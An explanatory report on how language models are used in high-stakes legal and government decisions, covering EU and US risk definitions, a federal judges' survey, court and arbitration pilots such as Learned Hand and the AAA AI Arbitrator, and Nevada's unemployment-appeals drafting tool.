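# Language models and high-stakes decisions: what is deployed and what could go wrong

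## What it means for a language model to make a high-stakes decision

A large language model, or language model for short, is a computer system that is trained on a very large body of text and produces text in reply to a prompt. Claude, GPT and Gemini are the best-known families. Most people first encountered them as chatbots and writing aids, but judges, arbitrators, officials and employers now also ask them questions whose answers may seriously affect somebody's life, such as whether a conviction should stand, whether a claimant qualifies for a benefit, or which applicants should get an interview. The model's share in the decision varies enormously between cases, and public discussion tends to blur these differences. For example, people use "AI judge" both for a search tool that a judge consults and for a system that would issue the ruling itself.

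### Language models and the older risk scores

Computers influenced decisions about people long before language models existed. The best-known example in criminal justice is COMPAS, a program that takes a fixed set of inputs about a defendant and returns a number estimating how likely they are to commit another crime. In *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications*, Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan (2024) call such tools "predictive AI" and criticize them, citing a 2016 ProPublica investigation that put COMPAS's overall accuracy at around 65% and a later study in which people with no background in criminal justice predicted about as well.

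A language model handles text in short units called tokens and builds its reply by repeatedly predicting a likely continuation of the text so far, using patterns from its training text. Unlike a scoring tool, it doesn't need its inputs fixed in advance. A caseworker can paste in a medical report, a claimant's letter and a page of regulations, and ask for a recommendation with reasons. Because the reply is prose, it can look like a reasoned ruling, which a numerical score cannot. The reply can also differ on a second run, because these systems usually choose among likely continuations with some randomness. Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, contrast this with a model from an earlier study of bail decisions, which always gave the same prediction for the same criminal history and other inputs.

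Kapoor and colleagues sort legal uses of AI into information processing (summarising, translating, searching), tasks that need creativity or judgment (drafting a filing, mediating a dispute), and predictions about the future. COMPAS falls only in the last category. A user can use a language model for all three, sometimes within one conversation, which is a large part of why its role is hard to define.

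### Which decisions count as high-stakes

A high-stakes decision is one that materially changes someone's liberty, safety, health, income, legal status, or access to work or essential services. Two governments have written much longer definitions, and the two cover different sets of decisions.

In the European Union, *Annex III* of the AI Act lists high-risk uses of AI in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration and asylum, and the administration of justice and democratic processes. In the United States, the White House Office of Management and Budget defines "high-impact AI" in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum to federal agencies. The term covers AI whose output is a "principal basis" for a decision or action that has a legal, binding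 or otherwise significant effect on any of six interests, including civil rights; access to housing, credit and employment; access to critical government services; and human health and safety. The memorandum also lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact.

| Decision | AI Act, Annex III | Office of Management and Budget, presumed high-impact |
|---|---|---|
| Court ruling | Helping a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to the facts | Sentencing, parole, bail and detention determinations in law enforcement; courts themselves fall outside |
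| Benefit claim | Assessing eligibility; granting, reducing, revoking or reclaiming benefits | Applying for or keeping federal benefits; detecting fraud; penalties |
| Asylum or visa | Examining applications and complaints, including the reliability of evidence | Risk assessments of foreign nationals, including for asylum, detention and travel |
| Job application | Recruitment and selection, including filtering applications | Federal hiring, pay, promotion and dismissal |
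| Loan | Creditworthiness and credit scores, except fraud detection | Federal loans |
| Medical care | Eligibility for public healthcare, health insurance pricing, emergency triage | Diagnosis, risk assessment and treatment; allocation of care in public insurance |

The American memo binds only executive agencies, so it doesn't apply to federal judges, state welfare offices or private hospitals. It also excludes national security systems. Annex III covers public bodies as well as private employers and lenders, but it covers little of medicine because medical devices come under a separate part of the AI Act.

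They differ more deeply in what makes a use high-risk. In Europe, this depends on what the provider built the system to do. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), released for consultation in May, state that human involvement "has no effect on the classification". A provider can avoid the label only by showing that the system does something minor, such as a narrow procedural task or preparation for an assessment, and never if it profiles people. In the United States, the classification depends on how much weight the output carries in the decision. A tool that recommends which job applicants to reject is therefore high-risk in Europe even if a person makes the final decision, while in a US federal agency it depends on how much the deciding official relies on the recommendation.

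The European label carries few duties for now. An amendment to the Act that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the obligations for Annex III systems, as the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reported. They will now apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator.

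### A scale of roles

Legal lists settle which decisions matter. They are less good at describing how much of a decision the model makes. Take a claim for disability benefit, and suppose the agency has a language model. It could give the model any of four roles:

- Finding and summarising. The model locates documents, pulls out dates and diagnoses, or condenses the file. A caseworker reads the result and decides.
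- Draft with sign-off. The model proposes an outcome and writes the reasons. A caseworker must approve each case before the outcome takes effect.
- Decision with sampled review. The model's outcome takes effect at once, and staff check only some of the cases afterwards.
- Fully automated decision. The outcome takes effect and nobody looks at the individual case.

A claimant whose file isn't sampled gets the same treatment she would get under full automation, but sampling gives the agency at least some chance of learning how often the model errs.

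The line between summarising and drafting is harder to draw than it seems. In its examples for courts, the European Commission leaves keyword search, transcribing hearings, proofreading and assembling a chronology from the evidence outside the high-risk category or exempts them from it. A system that drafts judgments is high-risk, even for small claims. So is one that reads the facts of a case, picks out the relevant precedents and suggests how they apply, even if it proposes no outcome. For visa files, the Commission would let a system sort documents into fixed folders and mark exact duplicates, but labelling documents "useful" or "less useful" already involves a judgment about the case.

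Summaries are hard to place on either side of this line. The Commission treats a bare transcript as harmless but warns that its view could change once a system summarises the transcript or selects the key arguments. That seems right, because a summary that leaves out one doctor's letter can lead to the denial of a disability claim without recommending anything. The Office of Management and Budget similarly wrote that risk can arise even when nobody notices that a decision was made, as when an application "silently declines to take an action".

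A tool can play any role in a decision, whether its use is informal, a pilot or routine service. In informal use, a decision-maker consults a general chatbot that the institution has not adopted for the purpose. In a pilot, the institution tries a system for a limited time or on limited cases. In routine service, the system is part of the institution's ordinary work. A judge might informally ask a chatbot to draft an entire ruling, while the court's official system only transcribes.

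The distinction has legal consequences. American agencies may exempt a pilot from the minimum safeguards for high-impact AI if it is small and short, the agency's chief AI officer has certified it, and people can opt in or out where possible. The EU's AI Act classifies a system by the purpose its provider defined, so a general chatbot that was never offered for judicial work is not a high-risk judicial system on that basis, even if a judge uses it informally. The Act can treat an organisation that repurposes a general system as its provider, but it is much less clear how that would apply to a judge using a chatbot alone. Informal use also leaves no contract or inventory entry for an outsider to find, so any count of deployed systems will miss it.

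### When advice becomes the decision

Most of the hard cases involve draft with sign-off, in which a model drafts a decision and a person approves it, because a signature is little evidence that the person reviewed the case. The record looks the same whether a caseworker read the whole file or clicked "approve" without reading it.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right has exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, that the law authorises, or to which the person has explicitly consented, and further safeguards apply to those. If "solely" were read narrowly, organisations could easily avoid the right by putting a person at the end of the process, because the decision would then no longer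 be solely automated.

The leading case is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) and usually called the SCHUFA judgment after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA for her data, it gave her the score and described the method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that the lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

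Article 22 requires a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. The court found the concept of a "decision" broad enough to include calculating a score, and SCHUFA's calculation was plainly automated. The effects were significant because, as the German court that referred the case had found, a low score led banks to refuse the loan in almost all cases. The court concluded that where a lender "draws strongly" on the score, producing the score is itself the decision. The judges also reasoned that if the score counted as mere preparation, the agency would escape the rules, and the lender could not explain a calculation it had never seen.

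The court's reasoning suggests that a language model's draft would count as a solely automated decision if officials nearly always approve such drafts, but the court did not have to settle whether heavy reliance within a single organisation has this effect. SCHUFA and the bank were separate organisations, and much of the court's concern was about the gap in protection between them. That gap is smaller or absent when an agency runs its own model and employs its own caseworkers. Reliance is also easier to prove with a score, where one can look for a cut-off, than with several paragraphs of draft reasoning that an official may have read closely or not at all.

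In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the US federal government's human resources office, applied the budget office's definition to recruitment in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026). OPM wrote that the test is "functional, not formal", meaning that it depends on what actually supplies the justification for a decision. A model's output is therefore a principal basis for the decision if officials approve it without independently reviewing the underlying record, or if they reject an applicant and their recorded reasons just restate the model's.

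This standard is demanding as written, but OPM uses it mostly to explain why common uses, such as résumé screening, will typically not be high-impact. The condition is that an official reviews the entire application package and would reach the same result from the source documents alone. OPM also wants agencies to adopt AI because hiring is slow, with a target of 80 days on average. These aims conflict. Reviewing every package in full leaves little time to be saved on screening, so an official who saves a lot of time has probably stopped doing it.

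The scale also shows how two seemingly contradictory statements in Posner and Saran's paper can both be true. They write that language models "have not been used as judges", and elsewhere that these models are "already being used by judges, arbitrators, and organizations". They make the first statement when explaining why they tested OpenAI's GPT-4o (a 2024 model) on a simulated war-crimes appeal instead of studying real rulings, as scholars of judicial behaviour usually do. They knew of no body of rulings issued by a language model. The second statement describes people who consult a model before making their own ruling, which could mean anything from looking up a doctrine to signing a draft the model wrote.

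Posner and Saran write in a note that language models "do not actually make decisions", since what they do is closer to prediction or calculation. They sensibly use the word anyway, because people also say that companies and countries decide things. For high-stakes uses, the useful question is whether the institution would have reached a different outcome if the model had produced the opposite output. The answer does not depend on whether the model does something like a judge's deliberation. Posner and Saran come close to this point when they discuss bail. They write that if the law required a judge to follow the algorithm, the judge's decision would be "hardly a decision at all".

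### Five facts about any system

To place a system on the scale, a reader mainly needs five facts, which news reports about AI in courts and agencies often leave out.

1. Is it a language model? Much of what goes by the name of AI is not. COMPAS is not, and neither was SCHUFA's score. Kapoor and colleagues describe software at the US Social Security Administration that flags benefit rulings likely to come back on appeal, for instance because the adjudicator never addressed one of the claimant's medical complaints. They call it a simple model. Evidence about how such tools fail may not carry over to language models, or the other way round.

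2. What does it output? A list of documents, a summary, a score, a recommendation and a finished letter of refusal leave very different amounts for a person to do.

3. Who approves the output, and before or after it takes effect? "A human is in the loop" is compatible with sign-off on every case and with a monthly look at a handful.

4. How often do people overrule it? Institutions seldom publish this number, and it needs care even when they do. An override rate of 1% may mean that the model is nearly always right or that nobody is checking. To tell these apart, someone has to decide a sample of cases afresh without seeing the model's answer.

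5. What was its status on a stated date? Announcements are not deployments. In January 2023 the head of DoNotPay, an American start-up, offered a million dollars to any lawyer who would argue a case before the US Supreme Court by repeating what the company's "robot lawyer" said through an earpiece. As Kapoor and colleagues recount, he soon backed down, and the company's website began to call the product an "AI consumer champion". Systems also go the other way, from pilot to routine service, without much publicity.

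### Unintended consequences

An unintended consequence is an effect that the people who adopted a system did not seek, which distinguishes it from deliberate misuse. For example, an agency might buy a language model to clear a backlog, after which claimants with unusual paperwork start losing more often. This is an unintended consequence unless the agency instructed the model to refuse more claims, in which case the refusals are agency policy.

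The classic treatment is a 1936 article by the sociologist Robert K. Merton, *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*. Merton pointed out that unanticipated effects need not be bad. The obvious cause is ignorance, and another is error, such as assuming that what worked before will work in new circumstances. People may also fail to consider other effects because they want the immediate result so much, or because they believe their values rule out considering them. Finally, a public prediction can change the behaviour it describes.

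Several of these are easy to recognise in automated decisions. The Public Safety Assessment, a risk tool used in American courts, was trained on 1.5 million cases from across the country. Kapoor and colleagues note that violent reoffending in Cook County, Illinois, was ten times rarer than in that data. Using the national tool there was an almost pure example of Merton's error of habit. People also change their behaviour in response to predictions, as when job applicants learn what a screening model scores highly and rewrite their résumés to match.

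Merton used the word "unanticipated", which is slightly narrower than "unintended". An agency may adopt a faster process knowing that it will wrongly refuse some people. Those refusals are anticipated but still unintended, and they matter just as much to the people refused.

### Concern ahead of use, and the case for slow adoption

Researchers began to worry about language models making decisions when there was little real use to study. *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues at Anthropic, 2023) tested Claude 2.0 on hypothetical cases, partly because audits of real systems are expensive and raise privacy problems, and partly because the researchers wanted to catch harms before deployment. They used a language model to write 70 kinds of yes-or-no question, from granting parole or a work visa to approving an organ transplant, and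 found that a person's age, race or gender changed Claude's answers in some settings. They wrote that they "do not endorse or permit" automated decisions by language models in the high-risk uses they studied, but noted that the first deployments in high-stakes settings had already begun.

A few months later, Kapoor and colleagues focused more on doubtful claims about what AI could do than on the harm it might cause. OpenAI had announced that GPT-4 scored around the top 10% on a simulated bar exam. Kapoor and colleagues replied that answering bar exam questions is not a lawyer's job, and that the model's training data might have included similar questions. Their broader argument was that AI's performance is easiest to misjudge in the uses that would change the legal profession most. Researchers can check a tool that sorts legal queries by subject, because lawyers agree on most of the answers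 and the tool has all the information it needs. Legal filings are harder to check because they have no single correct version. The paper also named false output as a significant hurdle to adoption in consequential legal settings.

That last point was about the models of early 2024, and later models have to be tested separately. The argument about evaluation is much less dated, because it does not depend on how good the model is. Even with a far stronger model, evaluators have no agreed answer to check a contested ruling against.

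By 2026 the complaint had reversed. Posner and Saran wrote that academic research "has fallen far behind developments on the ground", and gave this as their reason for not waiting for a more final model before publishing.

*AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that institutions will be slow to hand decisions to AI where errors could do serious harm. It distinguishes the invention of a capability from its spread, which takes time because organisations have to change how they work. The essay argues that spread is slower still in safety-critical settings, because a system that does well in development can fail in the field, and only careful trials will reveal this. For example, a sepsis prediction tool sold by the medical records company Epic looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Regulation adds further delay.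 The essay also observes that when institutions did use machine predictions to make consequential decisions about people, most relied on simple statistical methods that were decades old.

OPM's memo provides some support for this. It opens with the complaint that agencies may be harming federal hiring by failing to adopt AI. OPM evidently thought agencies had not moved quickly, even though the budget office had told them to more than a year earlier.

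The argument that serious errors will slow adoption applies to institutions, but a judge or a caseworker can start using a language model informally without waiting for an institution to act. The argument also depends on who bears the consequences of the errors. A hospital that harms a patient may face a lawsuit, but an employer whose software rejects a good applicant will usually never find out, and the applicant seldom learns why. If that is right, serious errors will slow adoption where the institution bears the consequences, and much less where the people it turns away bear them.

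## How far judges and arbitrators use language models to reach rulings

Judges use language models mainly for legal research. Few say they let a model draft a ruling, but two California courts and a large American arbitration body are trying out systems built to do that.

### A survey of US federal judges

The best figures come from the US federal courts. For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) emailed a short questionnaire to a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals court judges then serving. Between 2 and 19 December 2025, 112 of them replied.

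The questionnaire asked judges how often they used each of twelve AI products at work. About 62% had used at least one. When each judge is classified by the tool they used most often, 22.4% of all the judges used AI weekly or daily, 19.6% monthly and 19.6% rarely. The most widely used product was the AI research feature in Westlaw, a legal database, and 38.4% of judges had used that feature. ChatGPT was second at 28.6%, and no judge used it daily.

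Judges use AI more for research and document review than for deciding cases. Of the 110 judges who answered a question about tasks, 30.0% used AI for legal research and 15.5% for reviewing documents. Two (1.8%) said they used it to draft orders, opinions and other documents filed in cases, and three used it to edit them. Five said that it informed their decisions. Two ticked "make decisions" but were not asked what they meant by that.

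Fifteen judges who had reported using one of the listed tools, three of them weekly, then ticked "I don't use AI in my work". Jaitley and colleagues suggest that these judges overlooked their own use, or used the tools too seldom to think of it. Some judges may also not count a feature inside Westlaw as AI, since the term was deliberately left undefined in the survey. Asking judges only whether they use AI will produce a lower figure than asking them about a list of products.

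Judges' law clerks, usually recent law graduates, do much of the research and often write first drafts. The judges reported somewhat more AI use by others in their chambers than by themselves, and 39.8% said that staff used it for legal research. This is probably an underestimate, because several judges wrote that they didn't know what their clerks did. One judge who used no AI tools received findings from a spouse who did.

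Each judge sets the rules for their own chambers. A third of the judges permit staff to use AI, including a few who encourage it. Another 17.6% discourage it, 20.4% formally prohibit it and 24.1% have no official policy. Chambers with different official policies may still use AI in almost the same way. One judge who encourages AI forbids its use to generate the content of orders or opinions, and one who formally prohibits it lets clerks use it for research in Westlaw. Judges commonly commented that clerks may use AI to find authorities, provided they check them, but must do the reasoning and writing themselves.

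The 22% response rate limits what these results show about other federal judges. The researchers give a margin of error of 9 percentage points for a question on which respondents split evenly, but that covers only chance variation in which judges were sampled, and it assumes that the 390 judges who didn't reply resemble the 112 who did. The true share of users in the full sample could be anywhere from 14%, if none of the 390 had ever used a listed tool, to 91%, if all of them had. Both extremes are very unlikely, but the survey can't rule them out. The direction of the error is also unclear, since enthusiasts may have been more willing to reply and heavy users less willing. Only six appeals judges answered, too few to support conclusions about appeals courts. The survey excluded state judges, who are the majority of American judges.

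The figure on drafting is the least reliable. Given sampling error alone, two judges out of 110 could reflect anywhere from about 0.2% to 6.4% of the federal bench, or roughly four to 110 judges. Judges also had a reason not to report drafting with AI, because the questionnaire arrived about six weeks after two of their colleagues had publicly explained how AI errors got into their orders.

### Rulings with invented authorities

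In July 2025, Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, withdrew an opinion in a securities case after a lawyer pointed out that it misreported the outcomes of earlier cases and quoted passages that did not appear in them. The same month, Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, replaced an order that had blocked a state law on diversity programmes in public schools. The original order had named people who were not parties to the case and quoted words that were not in the law.

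Both judges explained what had happened in letters to Senator Chuck Grassley, who released them that October. A law school intern in Neals's chambers had used ChatGPT for research, against a rule that the judge had given only orally. A law clerk in Wingate's chambers had used Perplexity, an AI search service, to help write the draft. Both drafts reached the public docket before the usual checks. Neither judge had personally used a language model, so a survey asking judges about their own use could have missed both cases.

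*California judges are testing a new AI clerk*, a report by the Californian news organisation CalMatters, cites a database in which the researcher Damien Charlotin has recorded hundreds of AI errors by litigants, lawyers and judges. Nearly 90 of them occurred in courts in California after August 2024, and most of those involved lawyers or people representing themselves rather than judges.

Judges also repeatedly expressed fear of invented material in their comments in the federal survey. One judge's clerk finished a memo and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool to write one on the same question. Ten of the eleven cases it cited did not exist. The judge didn't know which tool the clerk had used, so the story doesn't show how well current models perform. Another judge had heard from a colleague about an AI summary of a transcript that included a witness who had never testified. This second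 error is more worrying because it is harder to catch. Anyone with a legal database can find out that a case doesn't exist, but catching a false summary requires going back to the transcript that the summary was supposed to save the judge from reading.

Arbitrators have also been accused of relying too much on AI. In November 2025 the law firm Gowling WLG noted that a party had asked a US court to set aside an arbitration award, alleging that the arbitrator had outsourced his role to AI. A Canadian decision has since set an award aside for overreliance on AI, according to Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions*. The article raises the question of how anyone could detect overreliance in an award with no glaring errors.

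One way to measure this use is to run published opinions through software that estimates whether a model wrote them. While AI drafting is rare, false alarms can distort the count. Suppose that a model wrote 2% of opinions, close to the share of judges who admitted to drafting with one, and that a detector caught all of these but also wrongly flagged 2% of the opinions people wrote. Out of 1,000 opinions, it would flag 20 correctly and about 20 by mistake. Researchers can measure the false alarm rate by testing the detector on opinions from before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, since almost any flag on those must be wrong. Even a perfect detector identifies only AI-written text, so it would miss a judge who asked a chatbot which side should win and then wrote the reasons unaided. It would also flag an opinion by a judge who decided alone and had a model polish the prose.

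### Learned Hand in two Californian courts

Learned Hand is a commercial product that its maker presents as an AI clerk. It combines language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The Superior Court of Los Angeles County began piloting it in February 2026 under a contract worth roughly $314,000, and Riverside County's court signed a $10,000 agreement the same month.

When a party files a motion, a court research attorney typically reads the papers, looks up the law and writes a memo that the judge uses to decide. In Riverside, seven civil and probate attorneys have access to the Learned Hand tool and use it mainly to draft these memos. The court's chief executive, Jason Galkin, told CalMatters that the attorneys do not use it to draft tentative rulings, the provisional decisions that California judges often issue before a hearing so that the parties know what to argue against.

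In Los Angeles, six judges and their research attorneys use the tool to do research, summarise motions and help draft tentative rulings, according to David Slayton, the court's executive officer. A spokesperson added that the court tests it on motions that judges have already decided, away from live cases, and that real implementation is months or years off. This is a sensible trial because the drafts can't hurt anyone and the court can compare each one with the judge's ruling. However, the contract also allows tests on live cases.

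Parties learn little about this use. Both courts' policies require disclosure only when generative AI wrote an entire document, so a ruling that a model drafted and a judge edited would not require disclosure. Both courts refused to say whether plaintiffs know that the tool is being tested on their cases. The company says it tests the tool for accuracy and bias, but it had published no results when CalMatters reported on the pilots.

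The Los Angeles contract also sets out how tests could extend to the criminal, family and probate divisions. In criminal cases, it specifically covers motions to suppress, which ask the judge to keep evidence out of a trial, and motions for post-conviction relief, in which a convicted person asks the court to reconsider the case. Nathan Hochman, the county's district attorney, called the possible use in criminal cases his greatest concern about the contract. He worried that a wrong ruling could imprison an innocent person or free a guilty one.

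In March 2026, two judges who lead the court's criminal branch told colleagues at a lunch that the tool might also help with petitions under the Racial Justice Act. The 2020 law lets people challenge California convictions or sentences as racially biased, and the courts have a surge of such claims. One judge who was present said the tool would draft a tentative decision on whether to deny a prisoner's petition or let it go forward. The court appoints a lawyer only if it finds that a petition has merit, so a prisoner could have no lawyer when the tool drafts that decision. The same judge feared that courts would "get stuck to that initial analysis". Slayton and the company's founder, Shlomo Klapper, both denied any plan to use the tool this way. The court's spokesperson later confirmed that the contract permits this use but said it had not begun.

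Emails from Riverside show how a tool can move from minor to grave matters without anyone deciding that it should. Klapper proposed starting with one common civil motion and then expanding quickly. He asked the court which motions caused its staff the most pain, and gave the Racial Justice Act as an example. A court executive named discovery disputes and attorney fees for civil cases. For criminal cases, the court suggested focusing on those with the largest paper records, such as death penalty habeas petitions (a condemned prisoner's challenge to the legality of the conviction or sentence) and parole revocation. This makes sense from the court's point of view because the tool saves the most time on long records, but the longest records tend to be in cases where people have the most to lose.

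Neither court has published a standard that the tool must meet before the court extends it to such cases. Los Angeles reviews the tool every quarter and says it expects the same things of it as of law clerks, including accurate research and sound analysis. Riverside says it has set no criteria because it doesn't yet know whether the tool helps its staff. Success on the civil motions would be weak evidence about the criminal ones, because deciding whether a lawyer's fee is reasonable is very different from deciding whether a prosecutor's remark carried a racial meaning.

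### The AI Arbitrator, from consent to signed award

In arbitration, the parties to a dispute agree to accept a private arbitrator's decision instead of a court's, and courts will usually enforce the resulting award. On 3 November 2025 the American Arbitration Association, a non-profit that administers arbitrations, opened its AI Arbitrator to two-party construction disputes that can be decided on documents alone. The association trained the system on its own past construction awards and refined it with examples that experts had labelled, according to its *AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025).

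The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), in force since 18 February, and its web page on the service, the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator*, together describe how a case runs:

1. The claimant files online and pays $2,500. The other side has ten business days to agree. If it refuses, an existing agreement to use the association sends the case to ordinary arbitration, and the claimant gets the money back.

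2. Each side submits its arguments, evidence and legal authorities, with ten business days for each round. Neither the AI nor the human arbitrator may consider anything else.

3. The AI summarises the claims, exhibits and law, and the parties correct its summaries. It then produces an overview of the whole case with a timeline and a list of key issues, on which the parties can comment.

4. The AI summarises the key issues for a human arbitrator, who can edit the summaries. It then analyses each issue, and the arbitrator can give it feedback.

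5. The AI drafts an award with brief reasons, including any damages and the split of costs. The arbitrator may approve, edit or rewrite any part, and then signs it.

After that, the arbitrator can correct only clerical, typographical or arithmetical mistakes.

Under the association's rules, both parties consent to have the AI "make a preliminary decision in the case" when they choose the process. The association's web page, however, says that a human arbitrator always decides and that the tool doesn't make case decisions on its own. The two statements are compatible, since this is draft with sign-off in almost pure form. But the rules describe the process better, because the model proposes who wins and how much they get before the arbitrator starts writing the award.

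How much independent work the arbitrator then does will depend partly on time and money. The award is due within five business days of the deadline for the parties' comments. The $2,500 has to cover both the association's fees and the arbitrator's pay, so it won't pay for many hours of reading by an experienced construction lawyer. But the arbitrator works on the issues before the draft exists, so a conscientious one will already be familiar with the case when it is time to sign.

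The law firm Quinn Emanuel suggests in its briefing *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) that the process may be more transparent than ordinary arbitration, because the parties can correct the summaries before the arbitrator relies on them. This is an advantage because a human arbitrator who has misread a contract seldom gives the parties a chance to say so before issuing the award. In *AI Arbitration* (2026), however, Gorer worries that arbitrators could become reviewers of a machine's output rather than independent adjudicators.

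The parties would have trouble finding out whether the arbitrator had signed the AI's draft award without reading it, because they would have only the final text to go on. They never see the draft or the AI's analysis of the issues, and under the rules they agree not to call the arbitrator or the association's staff to testify in any legal proceeding. Parties in ordinary arbitration don't see drafts either, but the arbitrator is normally responsible for those drafts.

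Consent may protect these awards from the kind of challenge brought in Canada and the United States. *International Arbitration*, a note by the law firm Akin Gump, warns that a losing party might argue that the tribunal exceeded its powers by using AI to reach its decision. That argument is harder to make if the party agreed at the outset to let the AI make a preliminary decision.

The American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator had not produced any awards as of March 2026, Quinn Emanuel reported, partly because both sides have to agree to use it. The association's June statement, *The AAA AI Arbitrator*, explains and defends the process at length but doesn't mention any awards. It is unclear whether there have been any since March.

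This also casts doubt on the advertised savings. The association says on its web page that "early results" show a 20–25% gain in speed and cost savings of 35% or more. Gorer calls similar numbers early estimates, which seems safer because there were no finished cases to calculate them from until at least March.

### Courts in other countries

In January 2023, a judge in Cartagena, Colombia, decided a dispute between the family of an autistic child and a health insurer. The ruling included several legal questions the judge had put to ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, and the chatbot's answers. In ruling T-323 of August 2024, the country's Constitutional Court found no breach of due process, because the judge had reached and justified a decision before turning to the chatbot. The court added that AI may not replace a judge's own reasoning, and ordered the judiciary's governing council to issue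 guidance.

The Colombian case therefore depended largely on whether the judge had reached a decision before consulting the model. The American systems would have difficulty passing that test, because they are designed to give the judge or arbitrator a draft before the decision. The test is also hard to enforce against informal use, since usually only the judge knows which came first.

Brazil has gone further towards regulating routine use. In December 2024 its Supreme Federal Court introduced MARIA, a generative system that drafts case histories and summaries of decisions. Resolution 615 of the National Council of Justice, from March 2025, lets judges use generative AI as an aid but leaves them responsible for the ruling. If a model helps to write a decision, the judge may choose whether to say so in the text, but the court's internal system must record it. The parties may be no better informed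 than those in Los Angeles, but Brazil's courts should be able to count how often judges use models this way, while American federal courts have to rely on a survey.

China's Supreme People's Court issued an opinion in December 2022 that allows judges to use AI output only as a reference, not as a replacement for their own decisions. ChatGPT had appeared only days earlier, so the drafters were presumably thinking of older systems. The intermediate court in Shenzhen has since adopted a system, launched in mid-2024, that uses a large language model to assist judges from the filing of a case to the drafting of the judgment. India is at an earlier stage. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Beyond the Courtroom* notes that the Indian Supreme Court produced draft AI regulations on 3 June 2026, a break from the scattered directions that most judiciaries have relied on.

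### Where these uses fall on the scale of roles

| Use | Role of the model | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Research tools in US federal chambers | Finding and summarising; drafting reported by two judges | Varies by chambers, December 2025 |
| Intern's research for Judge Neals | Finding and summarising | Informal, 2025 |
| Clerk's draft for Judge Wingate | Help with a draft that needed sign-off | Informal, 2025 |
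| Learned Hand, Riverside | Finding and summarising, including draft memos | Pilot since February 2026 |
| Learned Hand, Los Angeles | Draft with sign-off for tentative rulings | Pilot since February 2026, on decided motions according to the court |
| AI Arbitrator | Draft with sign-off | Open since November 2025; no award by March 2026 |
| ChatGPT in the Cartagena case | Finding, after the judge had decided | Informal, 2023 |
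| MARIA, Brazil | Finding and summarising | Official system since December 2024 |
| Shenzhen court system | Draft with sign-off | Official system since mid-2024 |

Riverside's place in the table is the least certain because research attorneys write two kinds of memo. Some only summarize the law on a motion, while others also recommend a decision, such as granting the motion, and so already contain most of a draft ruling.

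By design, every court and arbitrator in the table requires a person's approval before a model's ruling takes effect. Neals's and Wingate's orders took effect before anyone had properly checked them, which shows how that design can fail. The closest thing to a fully automated decision is a small step in the arbitration rules, in which the AI Arbitrator picks a human from the association's roster to review its draft. If a party objects to that person, the association removes them and the AI picks again.

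## Use in benefits, asylum, government grants and military targeting

Government agencies and armed forces mostly use language models for work that comes before a decision, such as summarising an asylum seeker's interview or listing possible targets. Nevada, however, has bought a tool that drafts the decision itself.

### Nevada's unemployment appeals

People refused unemployment benefits in Nevada can appeal to a referee, a state employee who hears evidence from both sides and issues a written decision within 30 days. Appeals piled up during the pandemic, and by 2023 more than 40,000 were waiting. The state's employment agency turned to Google for help with the backlog. Its chief information officer, Carl Stanfield, explained in Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025) that extra staff would not necessarily solve the problem, because referees need specialised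 knowledge of state and federal law.

Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits* described the new process in September 2024. The hearing doesn't change. Afterwards, the tool goes through the transcript and documents, retrieves relevant passages from a database of Nevada unemployment law and past appeals, and drafts a ruling that approves, denies or modifies the claim. A referee signs and issues the draft or, if they disagree with it, revises it, and the agency then investigates the discrepancy. The agency could learn a lot about the tool's mistakes from these investigations, but they also make correcting a draft more trouble for a referee than signing it.

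Nevada officials approved a $1 million contract with Google in August 2024 for an AI tool to use in unemployment appeals. The contract required that state workers find at least 90% of the tool's decisions correct, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*. The state wants the true rate to be somewhat higher. It is hard to say how demanding the 90% requirement is without knowing how often two referees would agree on the same appeal. All errors also count equally toward the rate, although wrongly refusing benefits to someone who has lost their job does more harm than wrongly paying them for a few weeks.

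The agency tested the tool on old appeals, where it could compare the tool's drafts with the referees' decisions. The tool sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law or failed to gather information from all the documents in an appeal. The agency's director, Christopher Sewell, told The Nevada Independent in March 2026 that both problems had been fixed, but teaching the tool to rule accurately was taking "a lot longer than we thought". The second problem is more serious for a process that relies on sign-off, because a draft that leaves out information from an employer's letter reads just as well as one that includes it.

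Outside evidence doesn't help much in judging the tool. In 2024, Google would not say which of its models Nevada would use. Its best model at the time answered 76% of the questions correctly on LegalBench, a test of legal reasoning, but Google's models have improved a great deal since, so the score is of little use in judging a system running in late 2026.

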